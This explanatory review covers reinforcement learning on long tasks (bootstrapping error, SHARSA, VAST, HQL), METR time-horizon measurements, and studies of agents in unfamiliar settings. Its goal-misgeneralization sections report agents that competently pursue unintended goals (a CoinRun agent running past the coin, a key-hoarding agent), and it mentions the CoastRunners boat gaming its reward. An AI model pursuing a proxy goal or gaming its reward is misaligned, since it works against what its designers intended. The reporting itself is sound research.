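Park and colleagues built a much simpler task to find out why the standard methods failed. The task is a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. Each state has two actions. The correct one moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the end. The correct actions are assigned at random, so the agent has to memorize all of them.

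They trained two versions of Q-learning with a neural network. The targets, without discounting, were

one-step target = reward + max Q(next state, a′)

64-step target = sum of the next 64 recorded rewards + max Q(state 64 steps later, a′)

Both versions bootstrap, but in a lock with 4,096 steps, the one-step version needs a chain of 4,096 estimates from the end to the start, while the 64-step version needs only 64. If every update adds a bias of 0.1 in the same direction, the value at the start is wrong by about 410 points with one-step updates and by 6.4 with 64-step updates.

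An error of that size matters most near the start. At the hundredth state, a wrong action lowers the agent's score by 100 points because the agent loses all its progress. At the first state, it lowers the score by only one point because the agent is already at the start. If the error raised both actions' values equally, the agent would still choose correctly. But when both values are off by about 410, the two errors need to differ by only a quarter of one percent to reverse a one-point difference. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action then stays at the first state forever.

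The one-step version's success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its values were also much further from the true ones, and the error increased with distance from the end. Training error alone would not have shown this difference, because the two versions fitted their own targets about equally well. Larger networks and lower learning rates brought little or no improvement.

The data covered every state and action evenly, so gaps in the data can't explain the result. But the data did favor the long updates, because every 64-step stretch consisted entirely of correct actions or entirely of wrong ones, while stretches in real logs usually mix the two.

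*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast the error in value estimates should grow. Without discounting, and along a fixed route whose final value is known, the error at any state is exactly the sum of the mismatches between each later estimate and its one-step target. If those mismatches are random and largely independent, many cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Mismatches of 0.1 would then typically add up to about 6.4 over 4,096 steps, compared with about 410 if they all had the same sign.

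Neither calculation matches what Xu and colleagues measured. When they lengthened a similar lock eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's error grew about a thousandfold. A constant bias would have made the error eight times as large, and independent noise less than three times as large. The mismatches themselves must therefore have grown with the lock. Slow learning may be part of the reason, since a one-step update moves information back by only one state and they used one million updates for every lock.

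### Bad actions inside a longer update

Longer updates, an apparent remedy, can undervalue a good action because they include whatever the recorded policy did next. Suppose a courier earns 20 points for a delivery and each minute of travel subtracts 1 point. The courier leaves the depot by the main road, which takes 4 minutes, and then makes a 15-minute detour to the customer's door. Another street from the same junction would have taken 5 minutes. Without discounting, a one-step update uses the best known action at the junction, which is worth −5 + 20 = 15, so it values the main road at −4 + 15 = 11. A two-step update includes the detour and gives −4 − 15 + 20 = 1. If the agent values another way out of the depot at 8, the two-step update makes it reject the main road because of the courier's later detour.

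Xu and colleagues combine the two sources of error in one approximate formula:

(typical error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

H is the horizon (the number of decisions), n is the number of steps per update, L is the average squared mismatch between an estimate and its target, and A is how much worse the average recorded action is than the policy's own choice. Suppose H is 1,000 and each mismatch is 0.1, so L is 0.01. One-step updates then give an error of about 3.2. Ten-step updates lower it to about 1.3 if A is 0.001 points, but raise it to about 9 if A is 0.01 points. Recorded actions that are only slightly worse than the policy's can thus cancel the benefit of longer updates, because their shortfalls all shift the value in the same direction.

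Importance sampling can correct this in principle, but it needs action probabilities that many modern policies don't provide.

### Splitting a task into subgoals

Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, makes decisions at two levels. The upper level generates 32 possible subgoals, based on where recorded trips were 25 or 50 steps later, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The lower level copies recorded actions that led to such a subgoal. With 50-step updates, a 4,000-step walk through the maze requires a chain of about 80 value estimates instead of 4,000.

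The table gives the percentage of test goals reached with a billion recorded steps, after the first fifth of training. "Longer updates" is SAC+BC with updates of 25 or 50 steps, and "two-level copying" uses subgoals without learning any values.

| Task | SAC+BC | Longer updates | Two-level copying | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 20 | 4 | 93 |
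| 24-button puzzle | 11 | 7 | 2 | 56 |
| Humanoid maze | 5 | 82 | 19 | 48 |

The maze gives the strongest evidence that bootstrapping error accumulates, since longer updates alone raised the score from 5% to 82%. Longer updates also helped on the 20-button puzzle, though more slowly. The score there reached 71% by the end of training, compared with 16% for ordinary SAC+BC.

Bootstrapping error does not explain the results on the cubes, because plain copying uses no value estimates and still scored zero. Copying with subgoals reached 27% by the end. Park and colleagues argue that a long task also makes the policy harder to learn, because the right movement at each step depends in a complicated way on a goal hundreds of steps away. A nearby subgoal simplifies that relationship.

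SHARSA only partly deals with bad recorded actions, because it assumes that the recorded behavior is nearly optimal within each short stretch. A variant, double SHARSA, relaxes this assumption by also choosing among 32 candidate actions at the lower level, and it reached 98% on the 20-button puzzle. More data didn't always help either method. On the cubes, SHARSA's final score was 36% with 100 million recorded steps and 21% with a billion.

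### Choosing the length of each update

In *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026) object to using the same update length everywhere. In their example, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid. The data contains two poor routes, and the best route combines good parts of both. Three-step updates miss it because one route starts with a good move but soon runs into a penalty, which lowers the estimated value of that move.

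Their method, VAST, learns a function G(s, s⁺, k), the reward an agent collects between state s and a state s⁺ that it reaches exactly k steps later. A second network proposes pairs of a subgoal and a number of steps. The value of a state then moves toward the highest available

G(s, s⁺, k) + γ^k V(s⁺)

In the courier example, VAST could use a one-step piece to the junction and then a piece of another courier's trip, so the detour would not count against the main road.

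Across 30 standard tasks from the same robot benchmark, VAST averaged 64%, against 59% for the best competing method. On 20 harder tasks, it averaged 12% against 7%. With four cubes, it reached 1%, while all the competing methods scored zero. In one large maze for a four-legged robot, a method with fixed five-step updates scored 37% and VAST scored 20%. VAST does better on several tasks but doesn't solve the long ones.

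VAST's formula can also overvalue lucky outcomes because it takes the maximum over states that the agent could reach, including those it would reach only by luck. IQL avoids this error by averaging over outcomes first. Tests in which the same action nearly always has the same result would not expose the error.

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), from Xu and colleagues, tests each recorded action before extending the update through it. It draws several candidate actions from a model of the recorded behavior. If the critic's estimate for the recorded action is at least as high as for every candidate, the update continues. Otherwise, the update stops there and uses the estimated value of the action the policy would choose. At the courier's junction, the detour is worth 5 and the direct street 15, so HQL stops before the detour and gives the main road the correct value of 11.

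Xu and colleagues tested this on locks whose data contained occasional wrong actions. Fixed 64-step updates failed even when 88% of the recorded stretches were free of mistakes. HQL had lower error than both one-step and 64-step updates at every length up to 4,096.

After a million training steps on stored data and another million with live practice, HQL succeeded 74% of the time on six groups of simulated robot tasks. The best of the simpler baselines, fixed eight-step updates, succeeded 49% of the time. With stored data alone, HQL reached 40%. In the large maze with a four-legged robot, its score rose from 1% before live practice to 87% after it, so the 74% result applies mostly to agents that can still practice live. On eight longer tasks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a version that chooses 25 movements at a time reached 82%, compared with 53% for fixed 100-step updates, but each result comes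 from a single training run.

HQL was meant to reduce accumulated error by shortening the chain of estimates, but this may not fully explain its gain. When Xu and colleagues counted how many steps its updates covered, 77% covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. The average is below 1.5 steps, so the chain stayed at least two-thirds as long as with one-step updates. Shortening it by that much should reduce accumulated error only modestly. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to choosing which updates to extend, which is plausible, since the same method without the choice did worst on average. But the choice depends on the critic's own ranking, as they acknowledge, and badly wrong values could lead HQL to extend the wrong updates.

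### Scoring whole attempts

Developers of language-model agents usually avoid this chain of estimates. GRPO scores whole attempts, so no estimate serves as the target for another, and a bias of 0.1 cannot build up to 410. Methods that train a critic, such as PPO, may still bootstrap to some extent.

A reward based only on the final outcome is a weak signal about which decision mattered, and in long tasks it sometimes provides no signal at all. If a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt, the agent succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. If attempts are grouped in eights, about 95% of groups contain no successes, and the agent learns nothing from them. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent succeeds in 37% of attempts, and most groups contain both successes and failures.

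Small gains in the reliability of each step greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 14 in a row. With the same odds, it can complete 69 at 99% reliability and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes can go further. An agent could therefore become much better at long tasks without ever training on one, if its individual steps became more reliable for some other reason.

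### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps the best-known record of how language-model agents perform on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long human experts take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A task that takes a person an hour might take an agent ten actions or a thousand, so the time horizon does not measure how many decisions an agent can make in a row. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task and fitted the curve to the logarithm of the human times.

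The measured horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

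METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

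Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line on METR's chart does not necessarily mean steady progress in handling longer chains of decisions.

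In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. He finds that the length of tasks agents could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favor tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. The internal data also has a selection problem, because employees decide which tasks to give an agent, but his comparison is a good reason not to treat the benchmark figure as a measure of performance on ordinary work.

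None of these measurements isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers may change the network's size, training text, available tools and amount of reinforcement learning all at once between models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, but any of the developers' changes could have contributed to these improvements. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. The weaker results on judgment are consistent with that explanation, but they could also occur because such tasks are harder or have fewer good examples in the training text. A direct test would train only some copies of one model with reinforcement learning on long tasks, then measure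 all the copies with the same tools.

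## Experiments with game and driving agents in unfamiliar settings

Researchers can move the goal in a game or change the weight of a simulated car and watch what the same agent does. They have found that agents fail in two different ways. For example, a delivery robot in a new town might lose its skill and hit kerbs or get stuck at junctions, or it might drive well but to the wrong place. If every customer in the training towns lived at the end of a street, the robot may have learned to drive there instead of to the customer, and in a new town it would pass the customer's door without stopping.

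In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar setting. It can lose its skill, which they call a failure of capability generalization, or it can competently pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent robot can use its skill to reach far worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one causes.

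### Measuring skill on new levels

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. CoinRun is part of Procgen, so a program generates its levels, and researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on new ones. They measure the loss of skill as

generalization gap = average return on training levels − average return on new levels

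If reaching the coin earns 10 points, an agent that reaches it in 95% of its training levels and 70% of new ones has an average undiscounted score of 9.5 in training and 7.0 in the new levels, a gap of 2.5 points.

Agents trained on too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions, as Langosco and colleagues note, and those sequences fail elsewhere. A larger set of levels makes memorizing harder and is more likely to include rare obstacles. If one level in a hundred has an unusually wide pit, a set of 50 levels has a 61% chance of containing no such pit, compared with 13% for 200 levels and less than 1% for 500. The gap between performance on training levels and on new ones therefore tends to shrink as the number of training levels grows. In the LEEP experiments described earlier, ordinary PPO trained on only 50 mazes did worse on new mazes than an untrained policy.

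Comparing an agent's scores on training levels and new levels can fail to show that it learned the wrong goal, because the same program generates both. If the program always puts the coin at the far end of the level, an agent that runs there and ignores coins can score equally well on both, and adding more levels of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### Racing unfamiliar cars

A harder test of skill puts agents in situations chosen to be unlike their training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) did this with Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game with about 500 cars. They ranked the cars by how unusual their specifications were, such as mass, size and weight distribution. They trained agents on the most typical 80% and kept the other 100 or so cars for testing, where the agents had to drive each car without receiving its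 specifications.

Their method, SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control), trains two policies at once. The expert policy receives the car's specifications, which a small network compresses into a short list of numbers. The adapter policy receives the last 50 observations and actions instead, and another network learns to estimate the same numbers from them by reducing

(the expert's numbers − the adapter's estimates)²

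Suppose one of the numbers happens to vary with the car's weight. A heavy car responds differently to the brakes and accelerator than a light one, so the adapter can estimate the number from how the car moved after its recent actions. After training, the adapter drives the car without help.

An older method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains the expert first, freezes it and then trains the adapter to match it. In SPARC, the adapter also drives throughout training, so the training data includes the consequences of its own bad estimates. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar cars with which each agent completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

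| Track | Current observation only | Observation and history | RMA | SPARC | Given the specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley (5.1 km) | 95.2 | 92.6 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Nürburgring (25.4 km) | 81.9 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Catalunya Rallycross (1.1 km) | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |

Among the agents that were not given the cars' specifications, SPARC finished most often overall. It still failed to complete a lap of the Nürburgring with 11% of the unfamiliar cars, and with 4% of the cars it had trained on. The track's length may explain many of these failures. If SPARC failed at the same rate per kilometre as on Grand Valley, it would finish about 91% of its Nürburgring laps, close to the 89% that Grooten and colleagues observed.

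The evidence that SPARC is fast is weaker. Grooten and colleagues divided each lap time by that of the game's conventional built-in driver, and counted an unfinished lap as twice the built-in driver's time. SPARC had the best average on two of the three tracks, but only because of the penalty for unfinished laps. Without the penalty, SPARC is on average about 3% slower than the built-in driver on Grand Valley, while the agent with observations and history is about 1% slower. On the Nürburgring, SPARC is about 1% slower than the built-in driver and the other agent is about 1% faster. Leaving out unfinished laps makes an agent that fails with the most difficult cars look faster. But on the rallycross track, SPARC and the agent with no memory both finished with every car, and the agent with no memory was slightly faster.

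The agent that received the specifications completed laps with at least 99% of its training cars on every track but, surprisingly, with only 85% of the unfamiliar cars on the rallycross track. An unusual car's specifications are also unfamiliar inputs, which could explain the drop. However, this agent also lacked the history that SPARC had, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the cause.

In a more controlled test, Grooten and colleagues varied one car's power and weight between 75% and 125% of normal during training, then between 50% and 150% in testing. SPARC completed laps in all but one of the settings, while RMA struggled with light cars that had powerful engines. When the game's developers later changed its physics, SPARC finished with more than 95% of the unfamiliar cars without retraining. In simulated winds beyond the training range, SPARC had the best average on two of three walking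 and hopping bodies, but its leads were small relative to the variation between runs.

None of these tests could show whether an agent had learned the wrong goal, because getting around the track quickly is the right goal in every car. An agent that keeps its skill therefore also earns a high reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still had the skill to get past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin, which was its intended goal, and ran to the end.

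The CoastRunners boat earned a high score by circling the lagoon, which its designers didn't want, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the same measure used to train it. CoinRun's reward was correct in every training level, but reaching the coin and reaching the end always required the same behavior, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that ignores coins would miss the coin, since such an agent would still run into some by accident. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than that, which suggests they had learned a little about the coin too.

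A small amount of variety in the training levels wasn't always enough to change what an agent learned. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, but the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner brought the agent near the cheese in all those training levels, so it had less to gain from looking for the cheese than if the cheese could be anywhere.

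In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to follow shape rather than color, and the training levels were consistent with either goal.

An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step toward the right goal as if it were the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which required a key that could be used only once. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did well by collecting every key it could find. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Half of the keys were useless, and the detours delayed the reward.

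### What predicts the goal an agent carries over

These experiments show that an agent can pursue the wrong goal in a new setting, but not how to predict which goal it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to predict this from an agent's training history. They trained twelve agents in small mazes, each to reach one object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents. For each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, they ran 100 episodes with both objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that no agent had trained on.

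The agents chose fairly consistently between the objects in these unfamiliar pairs, even though they hadn't been trained to choose between them. Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to score each object for each agent, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

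Shape usually predicted these choices better than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favored blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on red crosses. This is understandable because the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing them.

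When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives each feature a value and adds the values of an object's two features. In this model, training raises the goal object's total value to a fixed target and then stops. The more noticeable feature receives more of the increase.

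With the estimated strengths and all values starting at zero, an agent trained on red crosses gets 67% of the target value from the cross and 33% from red. An agent trained on red diamonds gets 56% from red and 44% from the diamond. If that second agent then trains on red crosses, red already supplies much of the target value, so the cross ends up with only 25% and red with 75%. The model closely resembles an old account of animal conditioning, in which an animal that already expects food after a bell learns little about a light added later.

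Brown and Young added 190 agents whose training mazes had also contained objects to ignore, and fitted the model to all 298. The model identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the last training goal was right in 77%, so the most recent goal alone is a poor guide to what an agent will pursue. A version that used all the goals but ignored their order was right in 87%. Order mattered a lot in some pairs of agents that shared a feature, but it added little to the average prediction. The researchers calculated these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the model, though its error was only slightly higher on agents they had left out.

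The study covers one kind of network, one training algorithm and one maze game, and each agent comes from a single training run. The ranking of features probably reflects the type of network, since earlier studies found that image-processing networks of this kind favor shape. The finding that earlier goals persist seems more likely to carry over to other systems, because it requires only that later training never penalize those goals. Brown and Young hope to apply the approach to language models, which go through many stages of training, but haven't tested it there.

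### Training on the levels with the most regret

Placing a few coins at random worked because the researchers knew which two goals to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes a method for preventing a wrong goal when designers don't know which one to expect, as long as the training program can generate some levels where that goal fails.

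Ordinary training maximizes the average return, which can be high even if the agent fails in rare levels. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in 1%. Regret in each level is the best possible return, which here is always 1, minus the return the policy earns.

| Policy | Return with cheese in the corner | Return with cheese elsewhere | Average return | Largest regret |
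|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the corner | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Go to the cheese, with some mistakes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Go to the cheese without mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The policy that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has a higher average return than the policy that looks for the cheese imperfectly. The perfect policy's average return is only 0.01 higher than the corner policy's, and real training may stop before achieving that gain. However, the corner policy has the highest maximum regret in the table. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose maximum regret is as small as possible.

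Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for each objective, with returns between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal leads to bad behavior, and let ε be how far training may stop short of its objective. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal everywhere. This doesn't prove that training will find that policy, only that average return is not enough to rule it out. Under minimax regret, however, every policy within ε of the optimum satisfies

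expected return in use ≥ best possible expected return − ε

This holds whatever mix of levels the agent meets after training. The policy's regret in the new mix cannot exceed its largest regret in any mix, and training has brought that maximum to within ε of the smallest achievable value. That value is zero because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. With an ε of 0.02, the mouse earns at least 0.98 in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner.

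Choosing mazes by regret rather than lowest return keeps the training useful. If the cheese is walled off, every policy earns 0, so a program that looked for the lowest return could choose unsolvable mazes, which teach the agent nothing. Regret in such a maze is zero because no policy could have done better, so a program that looks for high regret would not favor it.

The guarantee requires that the training program can produce the levels that matter, that the reward is correct in them, and that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. The robot zookeeper described earlier can't tell what a new map means, so no policy brings its regret to zero in every zoo. In such cases, the bound loosens by the smallest regret that any policy can achieve.

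A practical training method also has to find high-regret levels without checking them all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary training mix and keeps replaying those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL, which is more flexible, also makes random edits to those levels. Both estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever earned in a level minus its current average there. For comparison, the researchers also ran both methods with the true regret, which they calculated using a program that worked out the best possible return in each level.

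They trained agents on three small maze games and varied α from 0.001% to 10% of levels. Training on a fixed random mix of levels, known as domain randomization, failed in the cheese-in-the-corner game until α reached about 10%. In a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had needed no more than 2% in CoinRun, so the necessary α depends on the game. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner game at 1%, and ACCEL with the true regret stayed robust in all three games at every α above zero.

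The regret-based methods failed when the important levels were too rare for the program to find. If α was zero, prioritized replay had no such levels to return to. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. An engineer who knows to allow that edit already has some idea of what might go wrong.

The estimate of regret was a bigger weakness. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than the fixed random mix. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one on average. The estimated regret is zero, but the true regret is about two, so the method drops a level that the agent needs. High returns were hard to reach by chance in these levels, and ACCEL's extra flexibility made the error more damaging. The true regret came from a solver that searched thousands of routes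 through a small maze, and no such solver exists for a delivery robot in a real town.

### Whether these agents have goals

"The agent wants to reach the end" could be a claim about something inside the network or a short description of what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. They compare how well an agent's path is explained by it trying to maximize some reward, not necessarily the intended one, and by it following a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first explanation fits better but the agent earns little of the intended reward.

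The researchers checked this definition on a grid. The goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that went straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorized route. But they generated these paths with rules they had written, so the check shows only that the definition can separate clear examples. They did not run it on their trained CoinRun agent, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on which goals and rules they include in the comparison.

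In a further experiment with the CoinRun agent, researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, because "run to the wall" and "run right" describe the same behavior in training. The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases. This is good evidence for "run right", because an agent that had learned to run to the wall would be expected to stop there.

The same experiment makes it harder to say that the network contains a single goal. PPO's critic, which estimates returns, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. If the critic's values define the agent's goal, the policy did not pursue that goal, because it moved the agent past the positions with the highest values.

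The agent that collected keys gives another reason for caution. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to do that, since it already had them. A tendency to move toward anything that looks like a key explains the behavior better. Brown and Young's scores are likewise compatible with agents that move toward certain shapes and colors, without planning or any internal representation of a goal.

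Attributing a goal to these agents is justified when it predicts their behavior in new situations, as it sometimes did in the tests with the wall and with pairs of objects. Those successes don't justify assuming that an agent would find new ways to reach its goal if someone blocked the usual one. Testing that would require levels where running right leads to a dead end and the only route to the far end starts to the left.

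## Experiments with language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

The maze and racing agents began as untrained networks, so they learned everything from their training levels. A language model has already learned from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. It can name the rooms of a house it has never practised in and follow written instructions for a new task, so one might expect practice in one environment to help it in the next.

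Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested whether reinforcement learning in one environment improves an agent's performance in others. They used two small open Qwen models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five text environments. The agent buys products that match a description in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, makes Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in AlfWorld and moves around a grid in BabyAI. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, using GRPO with eight attempts per task, then tested every copy in all five.

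The table gives the change in the 7B model's score, out of 100, compared with the same model before this training.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
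| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the score by about 41 points in the environment where the agent practised and by 3.4 points in other environments. For the smaller model, the gains were about 51 and 3.3 points.

The agents adapted much better to harder tasks in a familiar environment than to unfamiliar environments. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. Most of what the agents learned therefore seems specific to the environment, such as which commands it accepts and where it displays useful information.

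### What carried over

The agent's largest gain in an environment it had not trained in was in WebShop, after training on SearchQA. It improved more in WebShop than in SearchQA itself. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar and then had trouble finding the relevant details in long pages of results. After training, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results.

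The largest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the other environments do not. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. That is plausible, but some of their other results count against it. After the same training, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, and the 7B model improved slightly in TextCraft and AlfWorld, which also have no list.

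The paper's explanation for why transfer to AlfWorld is hard has a similar weakness. It cites strict command checking and sparse rewards, but by the paper's own classification TextCraft has both, and every other copy of the 7B model improved there. A better candidate is AlfWorld's reply to an invalid command, which is always "Nothing happens," so the agent learns that the command failed but not why. The five environments differ in too many ways at once to test these explanations properly.

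One failure closely resembles that of the image classifier that repeated its wrong guess. The copy trained in AlfWorld got stuck on a SearchQA question, where it kept issuing nearly the same search and getting the same results. The copy trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific until it found the answer. Both agents could see their earlier searches, so the first one had the information it needed to change course.

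Xi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failures into types. In WebShop, inconsistent use of remembered information accounted for 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. These percentages don't show how often the error occurred across all attempts, and they depend on one model's judgment, so they are better treated as a hint about what goes wrong than as a measurement.

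### Training in several environments

Agents kept most of what they had learned in one environment after training in a second. The 7B model scored 82.5 in TextCraft when it had trained in WebShop first, compared with 80.9 for the copy trained only in TextCraft. Its WebShop score fell only slightly, from 86.5 to 86.3. Xi and colleagues found the same general pattern across all 20 ordered pairs of environments. An agent trained in all five environments in turn performed about as well as one trained on a random mixture of them, although it forgot more in AlfWorld and SearchQA.

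This is good news for an engineer who knows which environments the agent will face. But an agent trained in all five has no held-out environment left, so its high scores don't show how it would do in a sixth. The two-stage experiments are a better test of that because they leave three environments out of training, and their results were uneven. Training in TextCraft alone raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but adding BabyAI afterwards lowered it to 23.0. The order of training also mattered, since BabyAI followed by SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher and an AlfWorld score 10 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one works as an easy-to-hard curriculum.

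Frontier models, the most capable ones available, are far larger than these agents, and their developers can train them in many environments instead of one. In this study, doubling the size of the model hardly changed the average gain in other environments, but two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend. The results are good evidence that practice in one environment is narrow training, but weak evidence about how a model with much broader practice would perform in a new one.

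### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI systems, released a benchmark of new games that gives more direct evidence about frontier models. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that avoid language and outside knowledge and come with no instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

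*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes games in which an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal actions at each step. The agent gets no list of objects and no intermediate points to show whether it is making progress. To score 100%, it must complete every level of every game in no more actions than a human baseline, so an agent that wins by trying everything loses marks for the extra actions.

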